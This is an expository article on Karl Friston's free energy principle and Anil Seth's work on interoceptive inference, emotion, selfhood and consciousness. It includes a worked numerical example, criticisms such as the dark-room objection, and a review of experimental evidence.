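# Anil Seth and Karl Friston's free energy principle

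## What the free energy principle says

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle in papers from 2005 onwards. He argues that any organism that keeps itself alive can be described as minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. The widest versions of the principle extend this claim to any system that persists. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, builds on Friston's idea in much of his account of emotion, selfhood and experience.

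The free energy principle starts from how few of a body's possible states are compatible with life. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *Anil Seth Finds Consciousness in Life’s Push Against Entropy*, Seth said that he stays within a very small subset of the arrangements his body's parts could take, with a temperature that hardly changes, and that he has to work to remain there. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017), a mathematical review that Seth co-wrote, uses the example of a fish. A healthy fish nearly always has water around it, and a fish that stays in air for long will die. An organism that survives therefore mostly senses what is typical for its kind.

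### Surprisal and free energy

Surprisal measures how untypical a signal is. It is the negative natural logarithm of the signal's probability, −ln p(o), expressed in nats. It is zero for a signal that was certain to come and grows as the signal becomes less probable. Much of the literature calls it "surprise", which has caused a good deal of confusion, because surprisal is a statistical measure and doesn't require anyone to feel surprised.

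An organism cannot usually work out surprisal directly. To know how probable a chill on the skin is overall, it would have to go through every circumstance that could produce a chill, weight each by its probability and add them up, and with a realistic number of causes that sum is intractable. Friston's proposal is that organisms minimise a substitute which they can compute and which never falls below surprisal:

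F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the signal, or observation, and s is the hidden state of the world or body that produced it. The generative model, p, is a probabilistic model of how hidden states produce signals. It combines a prior, p(s), the probability of each state before any signal arrives, with a likelihood, p(o|s), the probability of the signal given each state. Together these determine p(o), the overall probability of the signal, and the posterior, p(s|o), the probability of each state given the signal. The distribution q(s) is the organism's current best guess about the state. Researchers call it a belief, though it need not be conscious and may be just a pattern of neural activity. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Free energy is therefore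 surprisal plus a penalty for any mismatch between the organism's belief and the posterior.

The formula has an awkward feature, which is that the posterior appears in it, and the posterior is as hard to compute as surprisal. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, a paper with both Friston and Seth among its authors, give the rearrangement that gets round this:

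F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E[ln p(o|s)]

The first term, complexity, is the distance the belief has moved from the prior. The second, accuracy, is the log probability of the signal given each state, averaged over the states in proportion to the belief. Both depend only on the model and the belief, which the organism has. Minimising F means explaining the signal well without changing the belief more than the signal warrants, which protects against fitting the model to noise.

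Variational free energy differs from thermodynamic free energy, although the equations look alike. Buckley and colleagues point out that nobody can measure variational free energy directly, because its value depends on interpreting the brain's variables as representing probabilities. The inequality in their mathematical review makes free energy an upper bound on surprise. Seth mistakenly writes of maintaining "a lower limit on surprise" in his 2015 essay *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, and one summary sentence in the review contains the same error.

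### A worked example

In a simple example, a body is either normal or cold. The prior probability is 0.8 for normal and 0.2 for cold. A chill signal has probability 0.1 if the body is normal and 0.7 if it is cold.

When a chill arrives, its overall probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, so its surprisal is −ln 0.22, or 1.51 nats. If the belief stays at the prior, complexity is zero and free energy is −(0.8 ln 0.1 + 0.2 ln 0.7), or 1.91. This is 0.40 above the surprisal because the belief has not been updated. Bayes' rule puts the probability of cold, given the chill, at 0.14/0.22, or 0.64. Updating the belief to this value closes the gap and lowers free energy to 1.51. On this account, that revision is perception. It cannot lower free energy further, because the chill is still there and still improbable.

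To get below 1.51, the animal must act. It shivers or moves into the sun until the signal changes to "no chill", which has probability 0.9 if the body is normal and 0.3 if it is cold. The overall probability of that signal is 0.78, and its surprisal is about 0.25.

| Signal | Belief that the body is cold | Surprisal (nats) | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chill | 0.20 (still at the prior) | 1.51 | 1.91 |
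| Chill | 0.64 (revised) | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| No chill | 0.20 (at the prior) | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| No chill | 0.08 (revised) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The animal needs to warm up only if its prior stays fixed. If it came to expect cold instead, with a prior of 0.8 on that state, the chill would have an overall probability of 0.58 and a surprisal of only 0.54. The animal would have greatly reduced its surprisal by getting used to hypothermia. So the prior on "normal" works as a target, like the setting on a thermostat. Buckley and colleagues write that such expectations in effect encode the organism's desires. They also note the assumption that these targets favour survival, perhaps because evolution produced them.

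### The principle, active inference and predictive processing

The literature often treats three distinct terms as interchangeable. The first, the free energy principle, is the general claim about organisms and other persisting systems. Friston applies it at almost any scale, from signalling between neurons to trends in evolution. In *Curious Inferences*, a short 2020 reply to critics, Seth, Millidge and colleagues call it "a framework, not a testable hypothesis in and of itself", and say its value lies in the testable hypotheses it helps researchers produce.

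Active inference, in the narrow sense, means changing the signal so that it matches the prediction, as in the warming-up step of the example. The phrase also names a modelling framework. A researcher writes a generative model for some task, such as searching a picture, and studies how a simulated agent behaves when it minimises free energy. Whyte and colleagues say the framework's novelty does not lie in unique predictions, since many narrower models in computational neuroscience are equivalent to or consistent with it. Its attraction is that the same two quantities, variational free energy and expected free energy, cover all the tasks. Expected free energy scores a plan by the signals it would probably bring.

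Predictive processing is a family of theories about brains, and so it can be wrong about brains. On these theories, higher levels of the cortex send predictions down, lower levels send back the errors, and what a person perceives is the brain's running prediction. Getting from free energy to prediction error takes extra assumptions. If all the distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the belief is sharply peaked and the variances stay fixed, then free energy reduces, up to a constant, to

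F ≈ (o − g(μ))² / 2v₁ + (μ − m)² / 2v₂

where μ is the best guess about the hidden state, g(μ) is the signal which that guess predicts, m is the value the prior leads the organism to expect, and v₁ and v₂ are variances. Both terms are squared prediction errors. Because each error is divided by its variance, a reliable signal counts for more than a noisy one. The inverse of the variance is the precision, a word that comes up constantly in Seth's work.

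Buckley and colleagues separate a "central theory", which explains cognition as Bayesian inference, from a "process theory" of how neurons might carry out that inference. Experiments could refute the process theory without refuting the central theory.

Seth relies mainly on predictive processing. In his 2015 essay, he treats it as a special case of the free energy principle and sets aside the principle's broadest applications, such as the idea that a fish's body is an implicit model of the water it swims in. He considers only cases where neural mechanisms plausibly make explicit predictions. In a footnote elsewhere in the same collection, he leaves open whether neurons really implement Bayesian inference or whether Bayesian concepts are just a useful way of interpreting what they do. He takes from the wider principle a reason why brains should predict at all, which is to keep the body alive.

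That is why the essay's title includes the word "cybernetic". Histories of predictive processing usually begin with Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physiologist who treated perception as inference. Seth finds this lineage too passive, with little about behaviour, and adds a second one that runs through the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and mid-twentieth-century cybernetics. Ashby studied how a system keeps its "essential variables", such as blood pressure and blood sugar, within viable limits. He built a machine, the homeostat, that randomly changed its own wiring whenever ordinary feedback failed, until it became stable again. He also argued that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. In 1970 he and Roger Conant argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

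On this reading, perception exists to serve regulation. Seth concludes that the theory should suit the sensing of the body's interior, which he calls interoceptive inference, even better than it suits vision, because an unexpected blood sugar level is usually bad news, while an unexpected sight may be welcome.

The argument is weak here because an organism's self-regulation does not show that its brain makes predictions. Seth's own essay gives the example of the governor on a steam engine, a pair of spinning metal balls that closes the throttle as the engine speeds up. The governor regulates very well and can be called an implicit model of the engine, but it predicts nothing explicitly. Seth answers that explicit inference is useful when many different causes could produce the same signal, which he thinks is the usual case. This is reasonable, but it is a claim about brains and their surroundings,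 and it needs evidence that the mathematics of free energy does not supply. In 2015 Seth called the experimental support for even the basics of predictive processing "only circumstantial".

### The dark room

An old objection to the free energy principle is that if animals act to avoid surprising signals, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The psychologists Sun and Firestone revived it in 2020 and added that the standard replies risk making the theory empty, because a defender can always redefine what counts as surprising to fit whatever the animal did.

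In *Being You* (2021), Seth replies that living things must let some things change so that others stay the same. In a dark room the light level is perfectly predictable, but the animal's blood sugar is falling. Low blood sugar is improbable under its model, so the animal has to go out and eat.

*Curious Inferences* gives a more technical answer. An animal that minimises free energy over a long period has to choose among plans, so the relevant quantity is expected free energy, which includes a term that rewards information. A plan scores better if it is likely to teach the animal something about its world, even if it increases prediction error for a while. Whyte and colleagues give turning on the light as the simplest case. Seth and his co-authors argue that this kind of curiosity follows from the mathematics and does not have to be added separately. They add that different versions of expected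 free energy predict different behaviour, so experiments can tell them apart. They concede that the approach may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry, the examples that Sun and Firestone had pressed.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks the problem is more fundamental. His *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025) is a commentary on Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He shares Seth's sympathy for biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, but objects to basing it on prediction. A male funnel-web spider can keep surprises down by staying in his den and ambushing whatever passes. To mate, however, he must leave and face the uncertainties outside, because no female will come to him. If some males always avoid surprise and others take chances, the risk-takers will leave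 the descendants. Seth's reply from *Being You* does not answer this objection, since the spider at home is well fed and stable, and reproduction does not consist in keeping anything the same.

Godfrey-Smith's other example is corals, many of which release their gametes into the sea all at once, on an environmental cue. Fertilisation depends on other corals of the species doing so at the same moment. A coral never registers whether it timed the release well, and good timing doesn't make the signals it receives afterwards any smoother. One might say that the population registers the result instead, as genes for good timing spread, but Godfrey-Smith replies that "prediction" is then a metaphor and no longer constrains what any individual does. He grants that selection sometimes favours strategies whose results vary little, but a risky strategy wins if its successes are large enough.

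Seth has since published a response to the commentaries on his article, which he lists as *The Stuff Matters: Consciousness, computation, and biology*. His earlier work already suggests one answer to the spider example. If the adult male has a model in which males of his age are out looking for females, being in the den becomes surprising. *Curious Inferences* endorses this kind of answer when it appeals to "optimistic predictions" that drive action. The answer works formally, and it also covers the coral, whose model need only lead it to expect a release of gametes when the cue comes.

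But the explanation for why the spider leaves is now natural selection, which gave him that target because males with it had offspring. Free energy describes how he pursues the target, not why he has it. Appealing to curiosity does not explain this either, since the spider does not go out to learn something, and the coral learns nothing. Godfrey-Smith's cases therefore seriously weaken the thesis that all behaviour serves a single imperative to minimise surprise, which he quotes from a 2022 textbook that Friston co-wrote, but they do not affect the mathematics.

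It is less clear how much of this applies to Seth. Godfrey-Smith is unsure whether Seth would accept the strong thesis, and the 2015 essay did not endorse the broadest claims. Godfrey-Smith also allows that predictive processing may be right about perception in complex animals and may matter for some kinds of consciousness. Most of what Seth builds on Friston needs only the narrower claim that brains predict and regulate their own bodies, and a spider sitting in his den is not evidence against that claim.

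## The 2016 paper on emotion and the body

In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston (2016) set out how a brain could regulate its body by predicting it. The article is a review and reports no new experiments. Seth and Friston apply a theory of movement, which Friston had developed with other colleagues, to the inside of the body. The resulting account of emotion and selfhood draws more on Seth's ideas.

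### Movement by prediction

On the traditional view, the motor cortex sends commands to the muscles. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, pointed out an anatomical problem with this. A command would have to drive activity in its target, but the fibres that descend from motor cortex resemble those that run from higher to lower areas of visual cortex, which seem to adjust activity in their targets rather than drive it. Adams, Shipp and Friston therefore proposed that the descending fibres carry predictions of what the movement will feel like.

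The relevant sense is proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement, which relies partly on stretch receptors in the muscles. On this account, to grasp a cup, the brain predicts the signals the arm would send if it were already reaching. The prediction travels down to the motor neurons of the spinal cord, where the arm's actual signals also arrive. The two differ because the arm has not moved. Reflex circuits respond by contracting the muscles until the signals match the prediction. The spinal cord cancels only the proprioceptive error, but if the generative model is good, the hand will also look and feel as the brain expected.

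Before the arm moves, its receptors correctly signal that it is still. If the brain gave those signals full weight, it would revise its prediction and the arm would stay still. Seth and Friston propose that the brain lowers the precision of the signals for as long as it takes to act. *Active inference and speech motor control*, the 2026 review that the cup example comes from, notes that researchers are still debating this account of action, so anything Seth and Friston build on it is also uncertain.

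### Set points inside the body

Seth and Friston apply the same scheme to interoception, the sensing of the body's interior. A prediction of blood pressure, for example, travels down to the autonomic nervous system, which controls the organs and blood vessels. If the returning signals differ from the prediction, autonomic reflexes adjust the body until the signals match it. The prediction acts as a set point, like the fixed expectation of a normal temperature that makes a cold animal shiver. In one of their examples, an embarrassed person's brain predicts the sensations of a blush, and the blood vessels widen to fulfil the prediction.

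Both men had worked on this idea before 2016. In *Anterior insular cortex and emotional awareness* (2013), Friston, with Gu, Hof and Fan, proposed that the anterior insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the brain, sends predictions towards the organs, and that autonomic reflexes use these predictions as a point of reference. In *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and the embodied self*, published the same year, Seth proposed that emotion and the sense of owning a body are based on interoceptive predictions. The psychologist Alejandra Sel discussed Seth's article in a commentary, *Predictive codes of interoception, emotion, and the self* (2014). She remarked that the claim that perception involves prediction was already familiar, but she found it new to apply this claim to signals from inside the body instead of assuming that the brain receives them passively.

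Autonomic reflexes can release stored glucose when blood sugar falls, but eventually the animal has to eat. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, explain why eating is harder to control than moving an arm. Blood sugar rises minutes or hours after a meal, so an error in blood sugar cannot guide the hand from moment to moment. The pathways for interoception and proprioception are also not directly connected at the lower levels of the nervous system.

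Their solution is a learned model that links the two. An animal that has learned that food in the mouth raises blood sugar can predict that it will be eating, and act to make this true. It corrects an error it can control now instead of one it can only affect later. It can also eat before strenuous activity, without waiting for its blood sugar to drop. This regulation in advance of need is called allostasis.

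Seth and Friston use low blood sugar to show how the brain might select between an autonomic response and a behavioural one. If the error signals about blood sugar have high precision, autonomic reflexes act on them and release glucose from the body's stores. If the brain lowers their precision, it can instead predict the sensations of preparing and eating a meal, and motor reflexes fulfil that prediction.

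The Gaussian formula for free energy shows how much precision matters. Suppose the brain expects a blood sugar level of 5 millimoles per litre and the signal indicates 3.5. If the signal's variance is 0.25, the error adds 1.5² / (2 × 0.25), or 4.5, to free energy. If the brain treats the signal as noisier, with a variance of 2.25, the same error adds only 0.5. The shortage of sugar is the same, but the pressure to correct it by reflex is nine times weaker.

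In practice the body can do both, and Seth had earlier acknowledged that an animal might draw on its reserves while it looks for food. A more serious difficulty is that the explanation depends so heavily on precision. Seth and Friston suggest that the brain infers precision from context and adjusts it through chemicals such as dopamine, which change how strongly neurons respond to an error. But unless researchers can measure precision independently, they can explain either response afterwards by assuming the precision that would have produced it.

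### Finding out and keeping control

An animal can act on its predictions to learn something or to keep something as it should be. Seth called these epistemic and instrumental active inference in *Inference to the Best Prediction*, a 2015 reply to the philosopher Wanja Wiese. Moving the eyes to the part of a scene that will identify an object would be epistemic, whereas shivering is instrumental.

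Wiese had compared perception to the testing of scientific hypotheses. Seth accepted that the brain looks for the best explanation of its signals, but added that in regulating the body, the best predictions are those that keep it stable under many kinds of disturbance. He used a four-legged robot built by Josh Bongard and colleagues as an example. The robot had no fixed model of its own shape, so it compared several rival models and chose movements for which they made different predictions. These movements were meant to gather information, but their ultimate purpose was to let the robot walk. Seth commented that the robot's self-model did not have to be accurate as long as it worked.

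Seth and Friston argue that control matters most inside the body, where experiments are risky because leaving the viable range can be fatal. For example, it would be dangerous to raise one's blood pressure sharply to see whether it came down again. They add that control and modelling are closely connected, since good control needs a good enough model.

Control and accuracy can still conflict. A cold animal, for example, survives because it does not correct its expectation of a normal temperature. Seth's interest in cybernetics contributes to the joint paper mainly by putting control ahead of accuracy.

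### Emotion and the self

In the nineteenth century, William James and Carl Lange argued that an emotion is the perception of a change in the body, so a person feels afraid because their heart is pounding. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer added in 1962 that the person also interprets the change based on the situation. They could interpret a pounding heart as fear when they see a dog, or as exertion after they climb a flight of stairs.

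Seth's 2013 article combined the two ideas, and the joint paper keeps his version, in which the content of an emotion is the brain's best guess about what is causing its interoceptive signals. The brain makes this guess at many levels at once, from the heartbeat to the meaning of the situation, with no sharp line between bodily processing and thinking. Predictions change the body through reflexes, and the body's signals revise the predictions, so neither the body nor the mind comes first. The paper leaves largely open what makes some of these predictions conscious, and it lists as an open question how the emphasis on control affects what bodily experiences are like.

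Seth and Friston treat the self in a similar way. They divide the experience of being a self into having a body, seeing the world from a point of view, causing one's own actions, continuing through time and being seen by other people. Interoception contributes most clearly to the experience of having a body. Their evidence comes from variants of the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter strokes a fake hand and a person's hidden real hand at the same time until the fake one seems to belong to the person. Seth and others produced a similar effect without stroking, by making a virtual hand flash in time with the person's heartbeat. A related experiment used breathing.

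These results are good evidence that signals from inside the body affect what people experience as their own body. They are weaker evidence for prediction, because a brain that only detected that the flashes and heartbeats coincided could produce the same illusion. Sel made a related criticism of the 2013 article, writing that there was no evidence yet that processing of the self follows the principles of predictive coding.

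The joint paper ends with René Descartes, who held that animals were "beast machines" which breathed, digested and moved like clockwork without thinking or feeling. He thought humans were different because they had minds. Seth and Friston write instead that if the same principles govern the regulation of the body and the perception of the world, experiences of selfhood may arise "*because of*, and not *in spite of*" our being beast machines too.

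Seth and the psychologist Manos Tsakiris expanded this into a theory of the bodily self in *Being a Beast Machine* (2018). They used instrumental inference to explain two features of how people experience that self. First, a person's own body, felt from within, does not seem like an object the way a cup does. They attribute this to the brain's aim of controlling the body's state rather than discovering its shape and location. Second, the self seems to change very little over time, which they connect with the need to keep the body stable.

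The reversal of Descartes is a bigger claim than the rest of the paper supports. The illusion experiments suggest that bodily signals shape the experience of being a self, but they do not show that this experience exists because the body needs regulating. In 2016, Seth and Friston called their conclusion only plausible.

### Anatomy and illness

Seth and Friston propose that interoceptive predictions come from what they call visceromotor areas, mainly the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. These areas send signals to the brainstem, which controls the organs, and to the middle and rear parts of the insula, which receive signals from the body. The visceromotor areas lack a well-formed fourth layer, where signals entering the cortex usually arrive. Seth and Friston cite earlier arguments that this structure suits them to sending predictions. Evrard (2019), in *The Organization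 of the Primate Insular Cortex*, presents a compatible model, based mostly on macaque monkeys, in which signals from the organs first reach a part of the insula that has this layer and end in areas at the front of the insula that lack it. But this anatomy only shows where signals can go, and the theory also requires them to carry particular information.

The paper's ideas about illness are hypotheses, including one from Friston's earlier work that some autistic infants cannot turn down the precision of interoceptive errors. The bodily sensations of being fed are absent when a mother is only smiling or talking, and an infant who could not ignore their absence might fail to learn that the mother who feeds and the mother who smiles are the same person. Seth and Friston acknowledge conflicting data on interoception in autism. One study linked unusual interoception to difficulty in identifying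 one's own emotions, which often accompanies autism, rather than to autism itself.

One proposal about depression is that signals from the body become noisy, so the brain relies more on its own predictions and regulates the body less well. This makes prediction errors larger and leads to fatigue. Another is that depression sets in when a person's brain has failed to regulate their body for so long that they come to believe it cannot.

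Seth and Friston returned to disorders of the self in 2022 in *I overthink—Therefore I am not*, written with Anna Ciaunica, Jakub Limanowski and Casper Hesp. They traced depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from their own thoughts and body, to a failure to adjust the precision of sensory signals. On their account, the brain explains this failure with the hypothesis that it is perceiving through a body but does not control its perception.

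### Testing the theory

In 2016 Seth and Friston admitted that direct evidence for or against interoceptive predictions and errors was lacking. Their case rested mostly on the assumption that the brain perceives the body by the same kind of computation that it uses to perceive the world. They made three predictions:

- Signals descending from the visceromotor areas carry predictions about the causes of interoceptive signals, and these predictions serve as set points.
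- Signals ascending to those areas carry prediction errors.
- The content of an emotion depends mainly on predictions and not on prediction errors.

Seth and Friston suggested testing these ideas with brain scans fine enough to separate the layers of the cortex, models of how the brain responds to natural variation in the heartbeat, and recordings from nerves in the body.

The prediction about descending signals is especially hard to test, because a regulator such as the steam-engine governor can have a set point without predicting anything. To support the theory, an experiment would have to show that the signal that resets a reflex also carries information about upcoming sensations, for instance by reaching sensory areas and cancelling the input they then receive. Tschantz, Pezzulo, Seth and three colleagues published simulations in 2022, in *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed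 forms of interoceptive control using active inference*. Such simulations can show that the scheme would regulate a body, but not that brains use it.

*Altered Interoceptive Predictive Coding in Functional Neurological Disorders* (Stoffel, Mouthon and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to a test. The researchers studied patients with problems of movement or sensation that neurological damage does not explain. They played sounds in or out of time with each patient's heartbeat, left some sounds out, and recorded the brain's electrical response to the heartbeat during the gaps. When the sounds have been in time with the heart, the brain can expect one with each beat, so a missing sound should produce a prediction error with no stimulus to cause it. Stoffel and colleagues report that this kind of processing is altered in the disorder. But the experiment examines whether the brain uses the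 heartbeat to predict sounds, which are events outside the body, and does not test whether predictions set the heart rate.

Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025), in *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, provide less direct evidence about the ascending errors. They scanned 41 people who rated cues and the outcomes that followed. Activity in the anterior insula tracked errors in how risky each person had judged the outcome to be. This shows that one of the areas in Seth and Friston's scheme handles a kind of prediction error, but the error concerned risk rather than the state of the body.

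*Functional movement disorder is associated with abnormal interoceptive brain activity*, a 2025 scanning study, found more activity in the middle insula when patients attended to sensations related to their illness than when they attended to other bodily sensations. Its authors suggest that this region computes interoceptive prediction errors, but that is an interpretation, since they did not vary what the patients expected. In *Respiration as a dynamic modulator of sensory sampling* (2026), the phase of breathing altered the flow of signals through a network that includes the insula and cingulate cortex. This fits the theory, but also fits other theories in which breathing affects the brain.

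The phrase "interoceptive prediction error" can also mislead. In *Interoception and dissociation in migraine* (2025), it means the difference between how well people think they sense their bodies and how well they do on a task, with both scores standardised. Seth and other colleagues used this type of measure in a 2016 study of autism. It may be clinically useful, but it compares a questionnaire score with a test score, so it provides no evidence on whether neurons signal errors.

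None of these studies confirms or refutes any of the three predictions. People who accept the general framework also disagree about the prediction on emotion. In *Disorder at the Synapse*, an active inference account of depression, Davey and Badcock (2025) write that we experience interoceptive prediction errors as feelings, such as hunger, anxiety or fatigue. Seth and Friston expected the content of feelings to come mainly from predictions. Both could be right if errors determine when a feeling arises and the revised prediction determines which feeling it is. An experiment could begin to separate the roles of errors and predictions by changing a bodily signal while a person's expectation stays the same. Feelings should change straight away if they depend on errors, but only when the expectation changes if they depend on predictions.

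## Whether the principle is a theory of consciousness

Most of what a brain regulates never reaches awareness. Nobody feels their pancreas release insulin, for example, even if the brain helps to control blood sugar by predicting it. A theory of consciousness has to explain why some brain states are conscious and others are not. A framework for studying consciousness is easier to provide, because it assumes that people are conscious and helps to explain why their experiences have the character they do, such as why a cup looks solid or why time seems to flow.

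Seth treats predictive processing and the free energy principle as frameworks. In *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates*, he and Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University, write that predictive processing "is not, in itself, a theory of consciousness", which they consider an advantage (Hohwy and Seth, 2020). In a shorter article from the same year, they call for "theories for consciousness science, perhaps more so than theories of consciousness" (Seth and Hohwy, 2020). But they also thought it likely that parts of the framework would eventually grow into a theory of consciousness. Mudrik et al. (2025), a group that includes Seth, already count it as one, listing his "Predictive Processing Theory" alongside four rivals.

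### The real problem

The philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem" is to explain why any physical process comes with experience at all. Seth prefers to work on what he calls the "real problem", which is to explain, predict and control the properties of experience in terms of what happens in the brain and body. In *Being You*, he compares this to biology. Biologists once wondered whether living things contained a special vital force, but the question faded as they explained metabolism, reproduction and other properties of life separately. Seth hopes the hard problem will fade similarly.

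Chalmers responds that the puzzles about life concerned what organisms do, such as growing and reproducing, whereas the hard problem remains even after someone has explained everything a brain does. Hohwy and Seth acknowledge that the hard problem may be too hard for any scientific approach. Even then, the real problem is worth solving, because doctors could use the results to treat hallucinations or assess patients who cannot communicate.

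Knowing which brain areas become active when a person sees something is not enough to explain the experience. For example, finding that an area responds whenever someone consciously sees a striped patch does not explain why the patch looks striped or predict what else would activate the area. Hohwy and Seth argue that predictive processing lets researchers interpret such findings by asking whether the area is sending predictions, prediction errors or estimates of precision.

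In his best-known application of this idea, Seth describes perception as a "controlled hallucination". The brain's best guess about the world comes from within, as a hallucination does, but sensory signals keep correcting it. In ordinary hallucinations, the brain gives too much weight to its expectations and too little to the signals.

Some experiments show that expectations can affect when something becomes conscious. In continuous flash suppression, a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye hides an image shown to the other. Suzuki, Seth and others found in 2019 that hidden virtual objects entered awareness sooner when they moved the way viewers expected from their own actions. This does not show that the experience consists of a prediction.

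The framework can also be too flexible. Lush and colleagues found in 2020 that people who respond strongly to hypnotic suggestion also report a stronger rubber hand illusion. Participants in such experiments may therefore feel what the situation suggests they should feel, which would weaken the illusion as evidence about how the brain combines bodily signals. Hohwy and Seth reply that a suggestion can be treated as a top-down expectation. That may be true, but if predictive processing can explain the illusion whichever way it arises, the illusion is poor evidence for predictive processing.

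### A principle that covers every thing

The biggest obstacle to turning the free energy principle into a theory of consciousness is how widely the principle applies. Hohwy and Seth accept that, in its most general form, it "may apply literally to every thing", including viruses. Minimising free energy therefore cannot be enough for consciousness unless everything that persists is conscious. It may still be necessary, but we learn little from that, because on the widest version of the principle nothing could persist without minimising free energy.

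Fields and other collaborators of Friston also write, in *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025), that the principle does not define consciousness and is not itself a theory of it, though it can constrain such theories.

Hohwy and Seth suggested studying animals that are almost certainly conscious, such as mammals, to find out what is special about the way they minimise prediction error. Perhaps these animals have explicit generative models, whereas a virus merely has a structure that suits its surroundings. Or perhaps they can predict the results of actions they have not taken, or model events over long periods. These suggestions did not yet have a worked-out mechanism. Vilas, Auksztulewicz and Melloni (2021), in *Active Inference as a Computational Framework for Consciousness*, argued that the existing proposals needed more refinement before they could count as a theory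 of how the process works, and recommended building computational models.

### The minimal theory

Whyte and colleagues approached the problem through such models, in the paper that both Seth and Friston signed. It first appeared in 2024, and *Physics of Life Reviews* published it in 2025. They say that active inference can do justice to the variety of experience "precisely because it is not a theory of consciousness". But they also argue that a small theory is implicit in the models researchers have built with it. They identify three core commitments:

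1. All behaviour, conscious or unconscious, minimises variational and expected free energy.
2. What a person is conscious of corresponds to what their brain infers about the state of the world, the body or the brain itself. An experience cannot change unless this belief changes, although a belief can change without affecting experience.
3. A belief is conscious if it is able to inform a choice between alternative courses of action. For this it has to be stable enough to outlast moment-to-moment changes in the senses, and precise enough to tell the alternatives apart.

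Whyte and colleagues say that the mathematics of active inference in some sense entails the first two commitments. But it probably does not entail the link between beliefs and experience, because no term in the equations refers to experience. Researchers add the link when they interpret a simulation.

The commitment about choice is the one that separates conscious from unconscious states. Whyte and colleagues infer it from what a model needs in order to simulate a person's reports. To report seeing a face, a person has to choose between saying that they saw one and saying that they saw nothing, so the model must represent distinct alternatives. Reflexes require only continuous quantities, such as the stretch of a muscle. On this theory, consciousness arises where the brain converts continuous signals into distinct alternatives that can guide a decision, even if they never do. A person who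 silently watches a sunset is conscious of it because they could act on what they see or describe it.

According to Whyte and colleagues, humans and animals with similar brains are conscious of something if and only if their belief about it meets this condition. They take no position on whether the condition would be sufficient in very different systems, so the theory does not settle whether a computer program that chose between plans in this way would be conscious.

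### A simulation of binocular rivalry

In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image, such as a house in the left eye and a face in the right. The person usually sees one image for a few seconds and then the other, rather than a blend. In many models, noise or neurons that tire cause the switches. In a 2019 model by Parr, Corcoran and others, which Whyte and colleagues rebuilt, decisions about where to attend cause them.

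The simulated agent has a belief about the image in each eye but can attend to only one eye at a time. For the attended eye, one observation has a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Both observations have a probability of 0.5 for the unattended eye, so its signals carry no information. The agent assumes that the images might change.

With Whyte and colleagues' settings, the agent expects each image to stay the same from one step to the next with a probability of about 0.69. If it starts certain about an image and then stops attending to it, its confidence falls to 0.69 after one step, 0.57 after two and 0.53 after three, which is close to a guess. The more uncertain the agent becomes, the more it could learn by checking. Because expected free energy rewards information, attention eventually switches to the neglected eye, and the belief about the other image begins to fade.

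If experience follows whichever belief is more precise, the agent's experience alternates as a person's does. The simulation also reproduced two known patterns. When Whyte and colleagues weakened one image, the agent spent much longer attending to the other. When they weakened both, it spent longer on each before switching.

The model explains why people switch more slowly when a second task distracts them, which is hard to explain if the switches are passive. But it does not test whether experience follows the more precise belief, because the researchers rely on that assumption to infer a change of experience from the simulation.

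The same is true of a model that Whyte and other colleagues published in 2022 to explain a dispute about the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. This area is very active when people report what they see, but much less active when they see the same thing without having to report it. The researchers simulated a task in which a second image makes the first hard to see. When the agent had to report the first image, it held the image in working memory by raising the precision of signals between two levels of its model. The upper level became very active and produced a late wave like one that electrodes record from people's scalps. When the agent did not have to report the image, the activity fell and the wave disappeared, but the upper level's belief remained strong enough for the agent to have reported the image almost every time.

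Whyte and colleagues conclude that the image can still be consciously seen when prefrontal activity is low. They cite later experiments consistent with the model's predictions, including one in which signals between visual and prefrontal cortex carried information about what people saw even when they made no report. These results support the model's account of brain activity, but Whyte and colleagues count the agent as conscious of the image only because it could have reported seeing it. Critics who think people can have experiences they are unable to report would reject that definition.

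### What would count against it

Whyte and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a core of basic commitments surrounded by assumptions that researchers may revise. If one model of rivalry fails, for example, they can replace it and keep the core. Lakatos considered this reasonable as long as the revisions lead to new predictions and do not merely explain failures away.

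They describe several findings that would do serious damage:

- An effect of attention that could not be modelled as a change in sensory precision would affect nearly all the existing models of attention.
- Rewarding people for seeing one of two rival images should make that image dominate, and reducing its contrast should offset the effect. The theory would be in trouble if, across many experiments, people did not trade off reward against information in this way.
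- An image that a person chooses to look at or attend to should enter awareness sooner than one that stimulates the retina identically but that they have not chosen.

The theory could also fail gradually if every new phenomenon needed its own complicated model, or if models of conscious and unconscious perception turned out to look the same.

In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) designed a test of the prediction about looking. The co-authors include Friston, Seth, and the leaders of two rival theories, Giulio Tononi and Cyriel Pennartz. Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's intrinsic causal structure, while Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism is another predictive processing theory. The three groups agreed on the experiments and registered their predictions in advance. *Integrated information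 and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) is a joint review comparing the theories.

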